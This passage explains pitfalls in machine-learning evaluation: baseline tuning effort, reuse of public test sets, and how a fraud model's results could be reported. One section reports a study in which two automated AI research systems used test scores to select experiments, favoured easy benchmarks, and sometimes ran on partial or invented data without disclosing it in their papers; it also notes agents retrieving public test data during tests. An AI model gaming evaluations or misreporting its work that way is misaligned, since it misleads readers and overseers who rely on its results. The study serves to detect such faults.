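A ranking also depends on how much effort researchers put into tuning each model. For TabZilla, the 36-table benchmark that Rubachev and colleagues audited, McElfresh and colleagues (2023) tried up to 30 settings per model within a limited time and chose between them using a single validation set.

Tschalzev and colleagues retuned XGBoost and a plain MLP on the same training and test data, trying 100 settings for each. They tuned both models once with a single validation set and once with five-fold cross-validation, then added the results to those of the 18 models already published.

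| Model | Tuning | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 100 settings, five folds | 1.77 |
| MLP | 100 settings, five folds | 2.10 |
| XGBoost | 100 settings, one validation set | 4.13 |
| XGBoost | Published result | 5.56 |
| CatBoost | Published result | 5.84 |
| MLP | 100 settings, one validation set | 6.09 |
| LightGBM | Published result | 6.85 |
| MLP | Published result | 10.79 |

The MLP tuned with five folds outranked all 18 published entries without any change to the model. XGBoost also improved and stayed ahead, so this doesn't show that MLPs are better than gradient-boosted trees. But XGBoost's lead over the MLP shrank from about five places to a third of a place.

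The MLP's result depended on five-fold tuning. With 100 settings and only one validation set, the MLP still ranked behind the published versions of XGBoost and CatBoost. The improvement from five-fold tuning may come from averaging as well as from better settings, because the five-fold versions averaged the predictions of five trained models. Averaging often improves predictions by itself, especially for neural networks.

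The new results also undermined TabZilla's explanation of when neural networks do well. McElfresh and colleagues had looked for properties of a table that correlated with the performance gap between the best neural network and the best tree-based model. In their original study of 196 tables, the gap's correlation with the logarithm of the number of rows was 0.63. On the 36 benchmark tables, it was 0.42 with the published results and 0.22 after five-fold retuning. The correlation with the size of the rarest class went from −0.85 to 0.18. With 36 tables, a correlation must be about 0.33 or stronger to be statistically significant, so neither was significant after retuning.

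The problem spread because McElfresh and colleagues had published their full results, which were convenient to reuse. Tschalzev and colleagues list five papers from 2024 that compared new methods only with these published scores. A new method could have beaten those scores through better tuning alone. The 36 tables were also chosen using results from the original tuning, so retuning the models does not remove all of its influence.

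The online catalogue *questionable practices ml* calls it "baseline nerfing" when researchers tune rival models less than their own. McElfresh and colleagues had no model of their own to promote. Limited computing time seems enough to explain their weak baseline, but it looks the same to a reader whatever the reason.

### Repeated use of a public test set

Thousands of researchers using the same public benchmark can collectively select ideas by test score, even if each team tests only one model. They abandon ideas that score badly, publish those that score well and build on one another's successes. Over time, the leading models may fit the peculiarities of the test set.

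The best-known check of this problem concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models stayed in almost the same order. A ranking can therefore remain useful even when the scores overstate how accurate the models are on new images.

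Researchers disagree about the cause of the drop. Roth cites it as an effect of reusing the test set, while Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. The size of the test set supports their view. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points, so even the best of a million equally good models would on average gain less than one point by luck. Researchers can gain more than this by adapting each new model to earlier results. But the most recent and accurate models tended to lose slightly less on the new images than the others did, whereas such adaptation should have made them lose the most.

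In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a likely reason for the extra difficulty. To match the original images, Recht and colleagues had selected new ones partly by the share of raters who agreed that an image fitted its label. Few people rated each image, so some images got high ratings by luck and were harder to recognise than they seemed. For the same reason, the best of ten models is usually worse than its score. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

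The ImageNet result offers little reassurance about small tabular datasets. With 200 test records and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If 100 equally accurate models made independent errors, the best score among them would be about 6.3 points too high. Tschalzev and colleagues note that researchers had used TabZilla's training and test splits for years in an earlier benchmark.

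One remedy is to restrict access to the test data. Roth has written software that blocks users from scoring a second model on the same test set, but they can get around this by restarting the program or splitting the data again with another seed. Nobody has shown that the rule reduces errors in practice. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a less strict method that allows repeated questions about the test data but limits how much information the answers reveal.

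*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* proposes competitions as a remedy. An organiser can keep the test outcomes private and score each team's final entry once, so that nobody can adapt a model to those outcomes. But the winning score will usually be somewhat too high because it is the highest of many.

Keeping test data private matters more now that AI agents can search the web during a test. Scale Labs found that these agents could find public test data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

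### Do AI research systems peek at test data?

AI systems that run their own experiments can repeat these mistakes much faster than people. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that use language models to plan studies, run experiments and write papers.

To check whether systems were peeking at the test labels, the researchers invented a task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so no language model could have seen it before. They then reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Each system completed 20 runs.

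Neither system trained on the test data. A few scores were above the limit because the systems had not used the full benchmark data. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and scored 71%, where the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 used part of the data or made up its own in five runs, three of which scored 100%. The resulting papers did not always disclose this, so a reader could have mistaken a perfect score on invented data for a result on the real benchmark.

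However, both systems used test scores to decide which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal.

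| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores strongly influenced The AI Scientist v2's choices and had a weaker but clear effect on Agent Laboratory's. The reversed results are artificial, since a model with poor validation results would rarely have the best test score by such a margin. But the experiment shows that both systems had access to test scores when choosing. Hiding those scores until the choice is final would remove the problem. Both systems date from 2025 and used older language models, so these rates may not apply to newer systems.

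The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy benchmarks more often when it could see the best published scores. It chose from the easiest of five groups 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever their difficulty.

Such faults are hard to find in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked another language model to detect four kinds of fault in a set of test cases, half of which were faulty. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding the code and the logs of every experiment raised this to 74%, but the model still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound cases. The researchers had inserted some of the faults themselves, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

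### What a report should state

Checklists such as REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI already call for researchers to document their methods. Roth argues that documentation lets a reader judge whether a score measures the right thing, though it does not prevent leakage. A useful report on Bob's fraud model would include the following details.

| Item | What Bob could write |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The model scores each payment before approval. The company retrains it every month, and outcomes take up to 60 days to arrive. |
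| Split | Separate tests on July, August and September. Each training set contains only outcomes known by the start of the test month. Customers may appear in both training and test data. |
| Choices | 100 settings for each of four kinds of model, chosen on earlier months. Five seeds for the final model, with the average reported. One use of the test data. |
| Baselines | The current live model, and LightGBM with the same features and number of trials. |
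| Uncertainty | Results for each month, with intervals based on resampling whole customers. |

The reported number of trials should include failed ideas and discarded random seeds, so that readers can judge how much luck may have raised the best score. If a researcher compared 100 models on the test data, and their AUCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, luck alone could make the best model look 0.025 better than it is. The test score would not need this correction if the researcher had made every choice using earlier data.

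Tschalzev and colleagues suggest a baseline of LightGBM tuned over 100 trials, with five-fold cross-validation, no time limit and a range of settings that has worked well in practice. Bob should replace the random folds with validation on later periods, but a well-tuned standard model is still the right comparison. If a new model beats only an untuned baseline, a reader can't tell whether the model or the tuning was responsible.

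Bob should also report the uncertainty of the difference between the models, because his decision depends on that difference. Suppose his new model's AUC is higher than the old model's by 0.012 in July, 0.004 in August and 0.014 in September. The average gain is 0.010, but with only three months of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.023, even if the months are independent. The data are therefore compatible with no lasting improvement, although the new model scored higher every month.
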